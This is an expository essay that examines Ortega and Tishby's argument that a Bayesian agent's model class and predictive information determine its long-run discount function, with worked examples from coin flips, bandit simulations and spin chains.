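# How a Bayesian agent's model of the world shapes its long-run discounting of the future

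## Discount functions and agents that learn

In economics and decision theory, discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Theorists usually build these weights into an agent's preferences. Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, argued that an agent that learns doesn't need built-in weights, because the set of hypotheses it can entertain about the world already determines, in the long run, how steeply it discounts the far future.

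A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent gives to a reward that arrives after a delay t. To value a stream of rewards, the agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results. The discount rate, −D′(t)/D(t), is the proportional speed at which the function falls at a given delay. At a rate of 5% per day, one more day of waiting reduces the remaining weight by about 5%. The asymptotic shape is the form the function takes at very long delays.

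Most of the literature works with two formulas. Exponential discounting has the weight e^(−kt), and its rate is k at every delay. Hyperbolic discounting, in the strict sense, has the weight 1/(1+kt), and its rate falls as the delay grows. A third family, the power laws t^(−c), also has a falling rate. Here are the weights at three delays, with k set to 0.1 per day and c to one half:

| Discount function | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
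|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−0.1t) | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.000045 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+0.1t) | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Power law, t^(−1/2) | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

The exponential and hyperbolic weights are almost the same at a delay of one day. At 100 days, the hyperbolic weight is two thousand times larger, because the exponential's discount rate stays at 10% a day while the hyperbola's rate, k/(1+kt), falls from 9.1% on the first day to 0.9% on the hundredth. The power law's rate, c/t, falls from 50% to 0.5% over the same period. Doubling the delay from 100 to 200 days roughly halves the hyperbolic weight and reduces the power-law weight by 29%, but it divides the exponential weight by another 22,000.

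At long delays, the 1 in 1+kt becomes negligible, so the hyperbola 1/(1+kt) approaches 1/(kt), a power law with an exponent of one. This partly justifies Ortega and Tishby's use of "hyperbolic" for any power law, but the usage is still loose. A pure power law is also infinite at zero delay, so it can describe discounting only in the long run.

### Preference reversals and Strotz's result

The difference between a constant and a falling discount rate can be observed in people's choices. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this pair of rewards as their example of someone abandoning their own plan.

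A hyperbolic discount function produces the reversal. With k at 0.2 per day, the $100 is worth 100/7, or $14.29, when it is thirty days away, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28, so the agent prefers the larger sum. When the day comes, the $100 is worth $100 and the $110 only 110/1.2, or $91.67, so the agent prefers the smaller sum. The switch happens when the earlier payment is five days away and both are worth $50. An exponential discounter never switches, because the extra day multiplies the value of the later sum by e^(−k) no matter how long the wait before it.

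Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that nothing else will do. Among discount functions that depend only on delay, the exponential is the only one that is time-consistent, meaning that a plan made now is still preferred when its later steps come due. His own illustration uses calendar years. In 1956 a person divides spending between 1957 and 1958, and the relative weight of the later year is D(2)/D(1). A year on, the same person looks at the same two years, but now the relative weight is D(1)/D(0). The old plan survives in general only if the two ratios are equal. Repeat the argument for each pair of neighbouring years and every ratio has to be the same number, call it γ, which leaves D(n) = γ^n. That is exponential discounting in discrete steps, with γ = e^(−k). (Computer scientists tend to call it geometric.)

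Strotz's theorem depends on the restriction to delay. He distinguished how far away a date is from the date itself. He might give special weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight would not change as the day came nearer. Lattimore and Hutter generalised his theorem to agents whose discounting may change with age. Their condition is that, for the dates still to come, the weights an agent uses at any later time must be proportional to the weights it used at the start. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and not at all about anything after it meets this condition, although its weights are not exponential.

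Strotz also assumed away risk and uncertainty. Between 1956 and 1957, his planner learns only that a year has passed, and all its expectations come true. The theorem alone therefore does not establish whether an agent that does learn will reverse its choices.

Inconsistent discounting can make an agent miss out on a lot of reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead, in an environment where it can collect a reward now or wait one step for a slightly bigger one. It waits, intending to collect at the next step. But then a bigger reward is again one step away, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and receives nothing.

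### Why economists chose one curve and psychologists another

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting to economics in 1937, two decades before Strotz's result, in an article about something else. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and to do that he needed to compare satisfactions at different dates. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He noticed that the individual in his model would make the same decisions when discounting afresh from each new moment, but he listed this among the minor points at the end, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum at all.

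Economists adopted the model anyway, before anyone had tested it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes this largely to the model's simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from a set of axioms, which gave it more authority than he had claimed for it.

Exponential discounting fitted the results of psychologists' experiments badly. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite work by George Ainslie, James Mazur, Leonard Green, Joel Myerson and others in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, as 1/(1+kt). They add that researchers have disputed how accurate the hyperbola is, and that the human discount rate varies with the size of the reward, so a person whose preference reverses when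 a million dollars is at stake might not reverse it for one dollar.

None of this determines the asymptotic shape of the discount function. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a third model in common use, shows why. In the form given in *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018), every reward after the first period is multiplied once by β, and the weights then shrink by a constant factor δ per period. With β at 0.8 and δ very close to 1, the agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which it values at about $88, but prefers the $110 when both payments are delayed by a month. Yet its discounting at long delays is exactly exponential. A preference reversal near the present is therefore evidence against a constant discount rate throughout, but rather weak evidence about how the agent discounts the far future.

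### Impatience and belief

Frederick and colleagues define time preference as a preference for utility now over utility later. They use time discounting more broadly, to cover any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive. The Scottish economist John Rae had already discussed both ideas in 1834. He thought that seeing a pleasure within reach stirs up a passion for it, which is a matter of taste. He also observed that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts, and attributed this to the danger of their work, since people who may not live long have less reason to save.

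The second kind of behaviour is as-if discounting, which looks like impatience but comes from beliefs. Suppose an agent has no preference between early and late rewards, but believes that a promised reward has a 10% chance of vanishing each day. It will value $100 a week away at 100 × 0.9^7, or about $48. An agent that expects every promise to hold but prefers early rewards, with γ = 0.9 per day, will arrive at the same value. Choices between such promises therefore can't distinguish the two agents. A credible guarantee of payment would distinguish them, because the first agent would then value the delayed $100 at $100, while the second would still value it at about $48.

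Fedus and colleagues give a version of the reversal that beliefs alone explain. A stranger offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, and most people sensibly doubt that they would be paid tomorrow. If both offers are moved a year away, many will wait the extra day, since a stranger who has kept a promise for 365 days will probably keep it for one more. In Ortega and Tishby's model, the as-if discounting comes from the limited amount an agent can learn about its future from its past, not from the risk of a broken promise. Following that idea requires an agent with explicit beliefs.

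### An agent that learns

A Bayesian agent that does not know a coin's bias (the chance of heads) starts with a prior, a probability for each bias it considers possible. After each flip, it multiplies the probability of each bias by the chance that bias gave to the outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one. These updated probabilities are the posterior. The agent's model class is the set of biases to which it gave nonzero prior probability.

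The model class limits what an agent can come to believe. Suppose one agent considers only two biases for a coin, 1/4 and 3/4, equally likely at first, while another starts with a uniform prior over all biases between 0 and 1. Both watch a hundred flips, of which sixty land heads. For the first agent, each surplus head triples the odds on 3/4, so twenty surplus heads bring the odds to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion to one. It expects heads next time with probability 0.75. The second agent's posterior is a Beta distribution with two parameters that both start at one. One goes up by one with each head, and the other with each tail. They now stand at 61 and 41, so the agent expects heads with probability 61/102, or about 0.6. The first agent can never learn that the bias is 0.6, however many flips it watches, because it gave that value zero prior probability and updating multiplies prior probabilities,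 so a zero stays zero.

The agents also differ in how long they keep learning, and this difference matters more for what follows. The first agent soon all but settles on one bias, after which further flips change almost nothing, while the second keeps refining its estimate in ever smaller steps for as long as the flips continue.

Information theory can measure this. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so it uses one bit for a fair coin's heads and two bits for an event with a one in four chance. Entropy is the average number of bits the code uses per outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, and a coin known to land heads three times in four has 0.81. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in encoding the other.

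Before any flip, each of the two agents gives heads a probability of 1/2, so encoding the second flip would take 1 bit. If the first flip lands heads, the agent with two hypotheses puts 3/4 of its belief on the bias 3/4, and its probability of a second head rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 5/8. Encoding a second head then takes 0.678 bits, and encoding a tail takes 1.415. The average is 5/8 × 0.678 + 3/8 × 1.415, or 0.954 bits, so one flip carries 0.046 bits of information about the next. For the agent that considers every bias, the probability of a second head rises further, to 2/3, and one flip carries 0.082 bits about the next. For an agent that already knew the bias, the figure is zero, because the first flip doesn't change its prediction for the second.

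Predictive information is the mutual information between an agent's past and its future. Ortega and Tishby base their argument on how fast this information grows as both lengthen.

Their simulated agents have to act as well as predict. They play a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. The player does not normally know these probabilities and wants to win as often as possible. Pulling the arm with the better record earns more for now, but giving up a pull on that arm to try the other might reveal that the record was misleading.

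Thompson sampling is a simple way to handle this tension. On each turn the agent draws a bias for each arm at random from its posterior and plays the arm with the larger draw. Suppose it considers every bias possible and has tried each arm twice. Arm *a* has paid out once and arm *b* both times, so the counts of wins and losses, again starting from one, are 2 and 2 for *a* and 3 and 1 for *b*. The probability that a draw for *b* falls below some value x is then x³, and the average of x³ over the posterior for *a* is 1/5. The agent therefore plays *b* with probability 4/5, which is also the probability it assigns to *b* being the better arm. As the counts grow, the draws vary less, and the agent settles on one arm without needing a rule for when to stop exploring.

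The rule contains no discount function D(t) or other preference between early and late wins. If an agent that follows it acts as though distant rewards matter less, its beliefs must be the cause.

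## How a discount function is derived from an agent's memory

Ortega and Tishby derive a discount function for such an agent by comparing the reward ahead of it with its predictive information. The reward grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the predictive information grows more slowly. If the agent's behaviour can respond only to as much reward as its predictive information covers, then the further ahead it looks, the smaller the share of the reward that affects its behaviour. An observer could describe that shrinking share as discounting. Some steps in the derivation are much weaker than others.

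### Memory in bits

A turn consists of an action and an observation, such as a pull on arm *b* followed by a payout. Before any experience, the agent gives each possible sequence of future turns a probability P(future). After some experience, the probability becomes P(future | past). The past therefore shortens the code for that future by

log₂ [P(future | past) / P(future)] bits.

For the agent that considers only the coin biases 1/4 and 3/4, a first head raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 5/8, so it provides log₂(5/4), or 0.322 bits, of information about a second head. It provides log₂(3/4), or −0.415 bits, about a tail. This value is negative because a tail takes more bits to encode after the first head. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values average 0.046 bits, as before.

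The agent can make these predictions without storing every flip. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that yields the same predictions as the full record, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest such summary. For a coin, it is the number of heads and the number of tails, because their order doesn't matter. Ortega and Tishby define the agent's memory as this statistic. They count the memory of the agent and its surroundings together, because a vacuum-cleaning robot with few internal states, for example, can use the objects around it as external storage.

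### Rewards inferred from probabilities

The next step connects these bits to reward. It uses a model of choice from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, where a decision-maker weighs expected reward against the cost of processing information. The agent starts with the probabilities P(future) and may shift to other probabilities Q(future), but shifting is costly. It chooses Q to maximise the free energy, a name borrowed from physics:

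Σ Q(future) × [R(future) + F(later)] − (1/β) × Σ Q(future) × log [Q(future) / P(future)]

R(future) is the reward within the stretch of turns being considered. F(later) is the value of everything after that stretch, found by maximising the same kind of objective from that point on. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. The constant β, the inverse temperature, sets how much reward counts relative to information. When β is large, the divergence matters little compared with reward, so the agent can steer towards the best future, but when β is close to zero, the agent stays near P.

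The best choice of Q is the Gibbs distribution, which Ortega and Tishby take to be the agent's actual probabilities after the past:

P(future | past) = P(future) × exp(β[R(future) + F(later)]) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The maximum value of the objective, F(past), is (1/β) log Z. Economists would call F(past) the certainty equivalent of the agent's prospects, which is the guaranteed amount the agent would accept in exchange for them.

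Suppose there are only two futures, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0 and nothing afterwards. With β = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives the better future a probability of e/(e+1), or 0.73, and the worse one 0.27. F(past) is the natural logarithm of (e+1)/2, or 0.62. With β = 10, the better future becomes almost certain, and with β = 0.1 its probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.52.

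Dividing the Gibbs distribution by P(future) and taking logarithms gives the identity on which the rest of the argument depends:

log [P(future | past) / P(future)] = β × [R(future) + F(later) − F(past)]

The left side is the information that the past supplies about this future. The bracket on the right is the rejoice, which is the future's reward minus the value the agent gives to all its possible futures together. The term comes from regret theory, where people judge an outcome by comparing it with what they might have had. Rejoice is regret with the sign reversed. In the example, the better future has a rejoice of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, which is also the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.5. The worse future has a rejoice of −0.62.

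The average rejoice in the example is 0.73 × 0.38 − 0.27 × 0.62, or 0.11. It can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by β. Ortega and Tishby print an inequality that contradicts this, in which the average reward given the past never exceeds F(past). In the example, that average is 0.73 and F(past) is 0.62. The inequality does hold for the average under the starting probabilities, which is 0.5, and the rest of the derivation doesn't depend on it. Averaging over pasts as well as futures turns the left side of the identity into the predictive information, so the average rejoice is proportional to the predictive information and grows just as slowly.

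This result is less informative than it looks, because none of the simulated agents maximises free energy. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose arms by Thompson sampling or at random. Ortega and Tishby take the agents' probabilities as given and infer the rewards that would make those probabilities optimal under the free-energy objective. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, call this an "as if" interpretation, as opposed to a claim about what the agent does while it reasons. As-if interpretations are not flawed in general, but this one defines "more rewarding" to mean "made more likely by the past". It would therefore fit any probabilities, since one can always take the logarithm of the ratio and call it a rejoice.

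In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) had made that equivalence an explicit axiom: the decision-maker gives more probability to what it finds more desirable. From this and two other axioms, they derived that a gain in utility must be a constant multiple of the logarithm of a probability. The futures in Ortega and Tishby's identity contain both actions and observations. The axiom is reasonable for actions, which the agent chooses, but much less so for observations, which it doesn't choose.

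Suppose an agent with a uniform prior over an arm's bias pulls the arm ten times and loses every time. Its probability of another loss has risen from 1/2 to 11/12, so the past supplies 0.87 bits about a loss and −2.58 bits about a win. According to the identity, a loss is now more rewarding than a win. In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun gave the agent and the environment separate parameters. They described an agent with a positive value for the environment's parameter as overly optimistic, because it treats the environment's moves as if they were its own. The 2016 model has a single positive β, which removes the distinction between agent and environment.

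Ortega and Tishby separate the "nominal" rewards, the slot machine's payouts, from the "real" rewards inferred through the identity, which they describe as internal and subjective. That wording allows for agents with unusual tastes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the losing arm, where the supposed taste for losses is a correct prediction of them. The problem extends beyond such odd cases to the agents they used to fit their discount functions. Those agents pulled arms at random, so their actions didn't depend on their past. Their past can inform predictions only of the payouts, which they do nothing to bring about.

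### Time counted in bits

Ortega and Tishby then give the agent a clock. They measure the duration of a turn by how much it changes the information in memory. Before the turn, the agent has some information about the turn itself and about everything after it. Once the turn is over, it has some information about what remains. The duration is the second amount minus the first, which simplifies to

duration = log₂ [P(turn | what follows) / P(turn | past)].

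A turn is long if it was hard to predict from earlier turns but is easy to reconstruct from later ones. A turn is short if the agent predicted it well, or if it was surprising but has no bearing on later turns. An agent that already knows the biases of both arms learns nothing from any turn, so every turn has zero length on this measure.

The definition has some support from psychology. When experimenters show people the same letter or face repeatedly at constant intervals, the later showings seem shorter. Ortega and Tishby also cite Failing and Theeuwes, who found that an odd item in a series seemed to last longer only if it signalled a relatively high reward. These results are about perceived time and don't show whether it is related to discounting.

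The argument for the clock is based on bandwidth. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can change only a few bits per cycle: those for its internal state, its position on the tape and the cell it is reading. A single turn of interaction can be arbitrarily complex, so a machine that always completed one turn per unit of time might need unlimited speed. Counting bits instead of turns avoids this problem. However, limited bandwidth only sets a minimum time for a change of a given size. Using that minimum as the actual duration requires two more assumptions: that the machine always works at full capacity, and that it never rewrites a bit without changing its predictions. An agent that has watched a million coin flips violates the second assumption, because it still has to update a counter after each flip although its predictions barely move.

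Michel (2024), in *Paper report*, a short study of Ortega and Tishby's model, pointed out that the durations within any finite sequence of turns sum to zero. The agent starts with no past, so it has no information from experience about the future. At the end, there is no future left to have information about. The durations are the changes in this information between the start and the end, and they cancel because it is zero at both points.

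This cancellation already occurs with two coin flips. For the agent with two possible biases, the first of two heads provides 0.322 bits of information about the second, so its duration is 0.322 bits. The second head uses up that information and has a duration of −0.322 bits. If the second flip lands tails instead, the first flip has the negative duration and the second the positive one. A negative duration has no obvious meaning for a clock. Ortega and Tishby mention negative amounts of information, which arise when the past is inconsistent with a particular future. Michel observed that the cancellation is a separate effect, because it occurs in every finite sequence. He left open whether negative durations are a feature of perceived time or an artefact of the model.

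He also ran an experiment to find out whether duration depends on how the agent makes decisions. He compared four rules on sequences of twenty turns:

- random choice between the arms
- Thompson sampling
- the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which always picks the arm whose payout rate could plausibly be highest
- Sat-UCB, a variant he helped to develop, which largely stops exploring once an arm is good enough

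Michel averaged the durations over a hundred runs for each rule. In the first half of the sequence, turns lasted longest under random choice, followed by Thompson sampling and then UCB, and were very short under Sat-UCB. He concluded that agents that explore more perceive longer durations, so perceived time depends on the decision rule as well as the model class.

Michel's ordering is hard to reconcile with Ortega and Tishby's simulations. By the same cancellation argument, the durations in the first ten turns add up to the information that those turns supply about the last ten. If random choice has the longest durations in the first ten turns, it should also have the most predictive information. Ortega and Tishby found that it had the least, and they treat their random players as a lower bound for the players that use Thompson sampling. Michel acknowledged that his results differ significantly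 from theirs. Estimation error may partly explain the difference, because he approximated the probabilities from 10,000 simulated runs, while twenty turns with four possible combinations of arm and payout allow about a trillion sequences. Both simulations support the claim that the decision rule affects perceived time, but they differ on the direction of the effect.

### The formula for the discount function

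Let z be the number of turns in the agent's past and also the number in its future. Subjective time, τ, equals I(z), the predictive information between the past and the future. R(z) is the total reward over the z future turns. In the simulations, R(z) grows linearly with z because each turn gives a reward about half the time.

Suppose that predictive information grows as log₂(1+z) and that each turn pays 1/2 on average. These round numbers are only for illustration, but they show why a clock that counts bits leads to discounting:

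| Subjective time τ (bits) | Turns z | Total reward R | Reward added by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 |

Each further bit takes twice as many turns as the last, so it covers twice as much reward, but the rejoice grows by the same amount with every bit. For the discounted reward to match the rejoice, the weight on reward has to halve with each bit. A weight that halves at regular intervals is an exponential discount function.

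In general, Ortega and Tishby require the discounted reward up to any subjective time τ to be proportional to τ:

∫₀^τ δ(t) × (dR/dt) dt = ατ

Differentiating both sides gives δ(τ) × dR/dτ = α. They set α to 1, which affects only the overall scale, and arrive at

δ(τ) = 1 / (dR/dτ).

If each turn gives an average reward of r, then R = rz, and the formula becomes δ(τ) = (1/r) × dτ/dz. The weight on a reward is the information that one more turn adds, divided by the reward it adds. Since r is constant, the shape of the discount function depends only on how quickly the growth of predictive information slows. The function's height has no meaning, and it need not start at 1.

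The formula mixes two kinds of reward. R counts payouts of the slot machine, the nominal rewards, while the rejoice belongs to the real rewards. Ortega and Tishby reply that the real rewards also grow linearly with z, so either kind leads to the same asymptotic shape. Their evidence is the entropy of the past given the future, which grows in a straight line in their simulations. They connect it to reward through the equation

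log P(past | future) = β × [R(future) + F(later)] + C

and call C a constant. But C equals log P(past) − βF(past), so it depends on the past. A longer past is a less probable one, and log P(past) therefore falls roughly in a straight line by itself. The entropy would grow linearly even if the real rewards never grew at all.

The agent's probabilities can't determine whether R grows linearly. Adding five units of reward to every future that might follow a given past would also raise F(past) by five, leaving the rejoice and all the probabilities unchanged. So the linear growth of R depends only on the payouts. That is enough to derive the shape of δ(τ), but it weakens the claim that δ(τ) describes how much of its own reward the agent responds to.

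A low rejoice doesn't show that an agent neglects the future. The rejoice measures how much better a future is than the agent's prospects as a whole, and this difference is zero for an agent with nothing left to learn. The formula then gives future rewards no weight, even though the agent may already be acting on a perfect forecast.

### Three ways for predictive information to grow

The shape of the discount function depends on how predictive information grows. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby had already found, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, that predictive information can level off, grow logarithmically, or grow as a power of the number of observations with an exponent below one.

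The derivation begins with the entropy S(N) of a sequence of N observations. For a long sequence, this is roughly a fixed number of bits per observation plus a remainder that grows more slowly: S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N). The predictive information between a past of length T and a future of length T′ is S(T) + S(T′) − S(T+T′), the number of bits saved by encoding the two together instead of separately. The terms proportional to length cancel, so predictive information comes entirely from the remainder S₁. A fair coin has no remainder, so ten flips provide 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 bits about the next ten. When the future is endless, the predictive information equals S₁(T). This grows more slowly than the number of observations, so in the long run almost all the information an agent observes is useless for prediction.

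Bialek and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of growth with a simulation from physics. A spin can point up or down, so a chain of spins is a string of binary digits. A coupling between two spins determines how strongly they tend to point the same way or opposite ways. The authors generated three chains of one billion spins each:

- In one chain, each spin interacted only with its neighbours, and the coupling was the same throughout.
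- In another, the interactions were again between neighbours, but the simulation drew a new random coupling every 400,000 spins.
- In the last, the couplings changed just as often but also linked distant spins, with typical strengths that decreased with distance.

They counted how often each string of N neighbouring digits occurred in a chain, and calculated the entropy of those strings for increasing N. The entropies of all three chains looked like straight lines when plotted against N. After they subtracted the straight part, the remainder was constant for the chain with a fixed coupling, logarithmic for the chain with changing couplings between neighbours, and a power law for the chain with long-range couplings.

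These differences match what an observer could learn from each chain. With a fixed coupling, only the last spin helps to predict the next one, so a longer record adds nothing. When the coupling between neighbours changes, the observer has one unknown number to estimate in each stretch, and the estimate keeps improving with more spins. With long-range couplings, the observer can also detect weaker and more distant interactions as the record grows, so the number of interactions to estimate keeps increasing.

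In the logarithmic case, the uncertainty about an unknown parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Narrowing a range by a factor of √N takes ½ log₂ N bits, so with K parameters, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N. Bialek and colleagues derive this formula for a wide range of models and show that its leading term doesn't depend on the prior. However, the formula can take a very long time to apply. In one of their examples, the only unknown parameter is the frequency of a sine wave that determines where data points tend to fall. If the prior allows very high frequencies, some wrong frequency will fit almost any small set of points, and the predictive information stays well below ½ log₂ N until there is enough data to rule those frequencies out.

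Power-law growth occurs when the number of parameters worth estimating increases with the amount of data. In a model with K parameters, the Nth observation adds information in proportion to K/N. If K grows as N^ν, with ν below one, each observation adds about N^(ν−1), and the total information grows as N^ν. In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby give the growth as √N for an unknown smooth distribution of a single continuous variable. They suggest that written language behaves similarly, because a longer text lets a reader use spelling, then grammar, then the subject of the whole work.

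Predictive information levels off when there is a limited amount to learn. This happens with a repeating signal, because an observer who knows the current point in the cycle can predict everything after it. It also happens when an agent has a finite list of hypotheses, because the most it can learn is which one is true.

Each kind of growth goes into δ(τ) = (1/r) × dτ/dz and produces a different discount function. The formulas for I(z) below are the ones that Ortega and Tishby fitted to their simulations, with a and b as positive constants:

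| Predictive information I(z) | Discount function δ(τ) | Shape in subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| a(1 − e^(−bz)), levels off at a | (b/r)(a − τ) | Straight line that reaches zero at τ = a |
| a log(1 + bz) | (ab/r) e^(−τ/a) | Exponential |
| a z^b, with b below 1 | Proportional to τ^(−(1−b)/b) | Power law, which they call hyperbolic |

The results for logarithmic and power-law growth follow from the classification itself, but the straight line needs a further assumption. Bialek and colleagues showed only that the information approaches a ceiling. Ortega and Tishby assumed that the approach is exponential after inspecting the simulated curve. If the remaining gap shrank as 1/z instead, the discount function would fall with the square of the distance to the ceiling. All three shapes are in subjective time, and converting to clock time changes them.

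### A clock that needs a longer past

Bialek and colleagues' growth laws describe a past of length z and an endless future, while Ortega and Tishby's I(z) compares a past and a future of equal length. This mismatch does not affect the classification. With equal windows, the predictive information is 2S₁(z) − S₁(2z). If S₁ is constant, so is this difference. If S₁ equals k log₂ z, the difference is k log₂ z − k, which grows at the same rate. If S₁ is a power of z, the difference has the same exponent and a smaller multiplier.

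An endless future also removes part of Michel's difficulty. The average duration of a turn is then S₁(N+1) − S₁(N), which is never negative because the future no longer shrinks as the agent moves through it. Individual turns can still have negative durations.

It is a bigger problem that I(z) serves as a clock running into the future. Someone who chooses between a reward in 100 turns and one in 10,000 turns has the same past in both cases. I(10,000), however, is the predictive information of an agent with 10,000 turns of experience. Suppose that S₁ = log₂ N, as for a model with two unknown parameters. The expression S₁(T) + S₁(T′) − S₁(T+T′) then gives these amounts of information:

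| Turns in the future | Past of the same length | Past fixed at 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.64 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.97 bits | 6.51 bits |
| 10,000 | 12.29 bits | 6.63 bits |

If the agent's past is fixed at a hundred turns, the clock slows down and never exceeds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, because a hundred turns contain no more information than that about the future, however long the future is. The reward ahead still grows without limit. Putting this clock into Ortega and Tishby's formula gives a weight that falls to zero at 6.64 bits instead of declining exponentially forever. Power-law growth is also bounded when the past is fixed. The exponential and power-law discount functions therefore require the agent's experience to grow with the distance it looks ahead, so they do not describe how one agent, at one moment, weighs rewards at different delays.

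## Agents that know the answer or choose among four hypotheses

Ortega and Tishby simulated agents with increasingly large model classes on the same two-armed bandit and measured how predictive information and reward grew as the runs got longer. The two simplest agents are small enough to check by hand. The informed agent already knows the bias of each arm. The finite agent knows only that each bias is either 1/4 or 3/4, which leaves four possible pairs.

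### The simulation

Each pull of an arm pays either 1 or nothing. For the learning agents, the simulation drew the true biases at the start of each run from the agent's own prior, so the truth was always among the agent's hypotheses. It then generated a sequence of turns and split it into a past and a future of equal length. Ortega and Tishby did this for 21 lengths of past, from 1 turn to 201 in steps of 10.

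At each length, they recorded the total payout in the future half and the number of bits needed to encode that half given the past, and averaged both over 1,000 sequences. They estimated the number of bits needed without the past by averaging the probability of the same future over 3,000 simulated pasts. The predictive information is the difference between the two code lengths.

Ortega and Tishby ran each agent once with Thompson sampling and once with a uniform random policy, which always picks each arm with probability 1/2. The random runs separate learning about the bandit from learning how to play it. They fitted discount functions only to the random runs and offered them as lower bounds for the agents that use Thompson sampling.

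Their argument supports a lower bound on predictive information, but not on the discount function. In their simulations, the finite agent's predictive information is higher under Thompson sampling at first, and the two curves later converge. The Thompson sampling curve must therefore climb more slowly at some point before they meet, and the discount function depends on how fast the curve climbs. It also depends on the reward per turn, which is higher under Thompson sampling. Once the finite agent has settled on the better arm, that arm gives a reward with probability 3/4 in three of the four equally likely cases, and with probability 1/4 when both arms are bad. The average is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.625 per turn (own calculation), compared with 0.5 for the random player. If both gain information at the same speed, the formula weights the better player's future rewards a fifth less.

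### Four hypotheses and two bits

The finite agent starts with a probability of 1/4 for each pair of biases. Suppose it wins once and loses once on arm *a*, then wins twice on arm *b*. Each win triples the odds that an arm's bias is 3/4, and each loss divides them by three. The odds are therefore even for *a* and nine to one for *b*. The two pairs in which *b* has a bias of 3/4 now have a probability of 45% each, and the other two have 5% each. The agent's uncertainty about the pair has fallen from 2 bits to 1.47.

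It can never learn more than those 2 bits, because picking one of four equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A formula from Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, shows how this limits predictive information. They studied sequences in which chance sets an unknown parameter Θ once and Θ then governs every observation. Here Θ is the pair of biases. With H for entropy and I for mutual information, their formula is

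I(past; future) = I(past; future | Θ) + H(Θ) + H(Θ | past and future) − H(Θ | past) − H(Θ | future).

The first term on the right is the information the past gives about the future once the biases are known. It is zero under the random policy, because the turns are then independent. H(Θ) is 2 bits. The other terms are the uncertainty about Θ that remains after seeing the past, the future or both, and they shrink to zero as the run gets longer. Predictive information therefore approaches 2 bits (own calculation). Under Thompson sampling the first term need not be zero, because bad luck on a good arm can keep the agent away from it for a while.

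The formula that Ortega and Tishby fitted has almost exactly this ceiling:

I(z) = 2.0107 × (1 − e^(−0.0567z)).

The extra 0.0107 bits must be an error in the fit or the estimates. The ceiling also rules out Michel's description, in the secondary literature, of this agent as choosing between two possible environments, because that would have capped predictive information at 1 bit.

Putting the fit into the formula for the discount function takes two steps. The random player's fitted reward is 0.5013 per turn, so the slope of the line is 0.0567/0.5013, or 0.1131, and its height at zero is 2.0107 × 0.1131, or 0.2274. This gives

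δ(τ) = max(0, 0.2274 − 0.1131τ).

The weight halves after one bit of subjective time and reaches zero at 0.2274/0.1131, or 2.01 bits (own calculation), which is about the two-bit ceiling. The agent still cares about reward after any finite number of turns, because some uncertainty remains and its subjective time approaches 2 bits without reaching it.

### Whether the line is straight

Ortega and Tishby chose the exponential in this fit by eye, but it has a theoretical basis. In *The asymptotics of posterior entropy and error probability for Bayesian estimation*, Kanaya and Han (1995) proved that when an unknown parameter has a finite number of possible values and the observations are independent, the remaining uncertainty decays exponentially. The two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart set the rate.

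For the finite agent, the hardest pairs of hypotheses to tell apart differ in the bias of only one arm, because the random player spends half its turns on the other arm, where the outcomes don't help separate them. The theorem uses the Chernoff information. Calculating it in this symmetric case means multiplying the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to each outcome, taking the square root of each product and adding up the results. Turns on the uninformative arm contribute 1/2 to the sum, and turns on the other arm contribute 1/2 × 2 × √(3/4 × 1/4), for a total of 0.933 (own calculation). In the long run, each turn therefore removes about 6.7% of the remaining uncertainty, a rate of −ln 0.933 = 0.069. The fitted rate is 0.0567, or 5.5% per turn.

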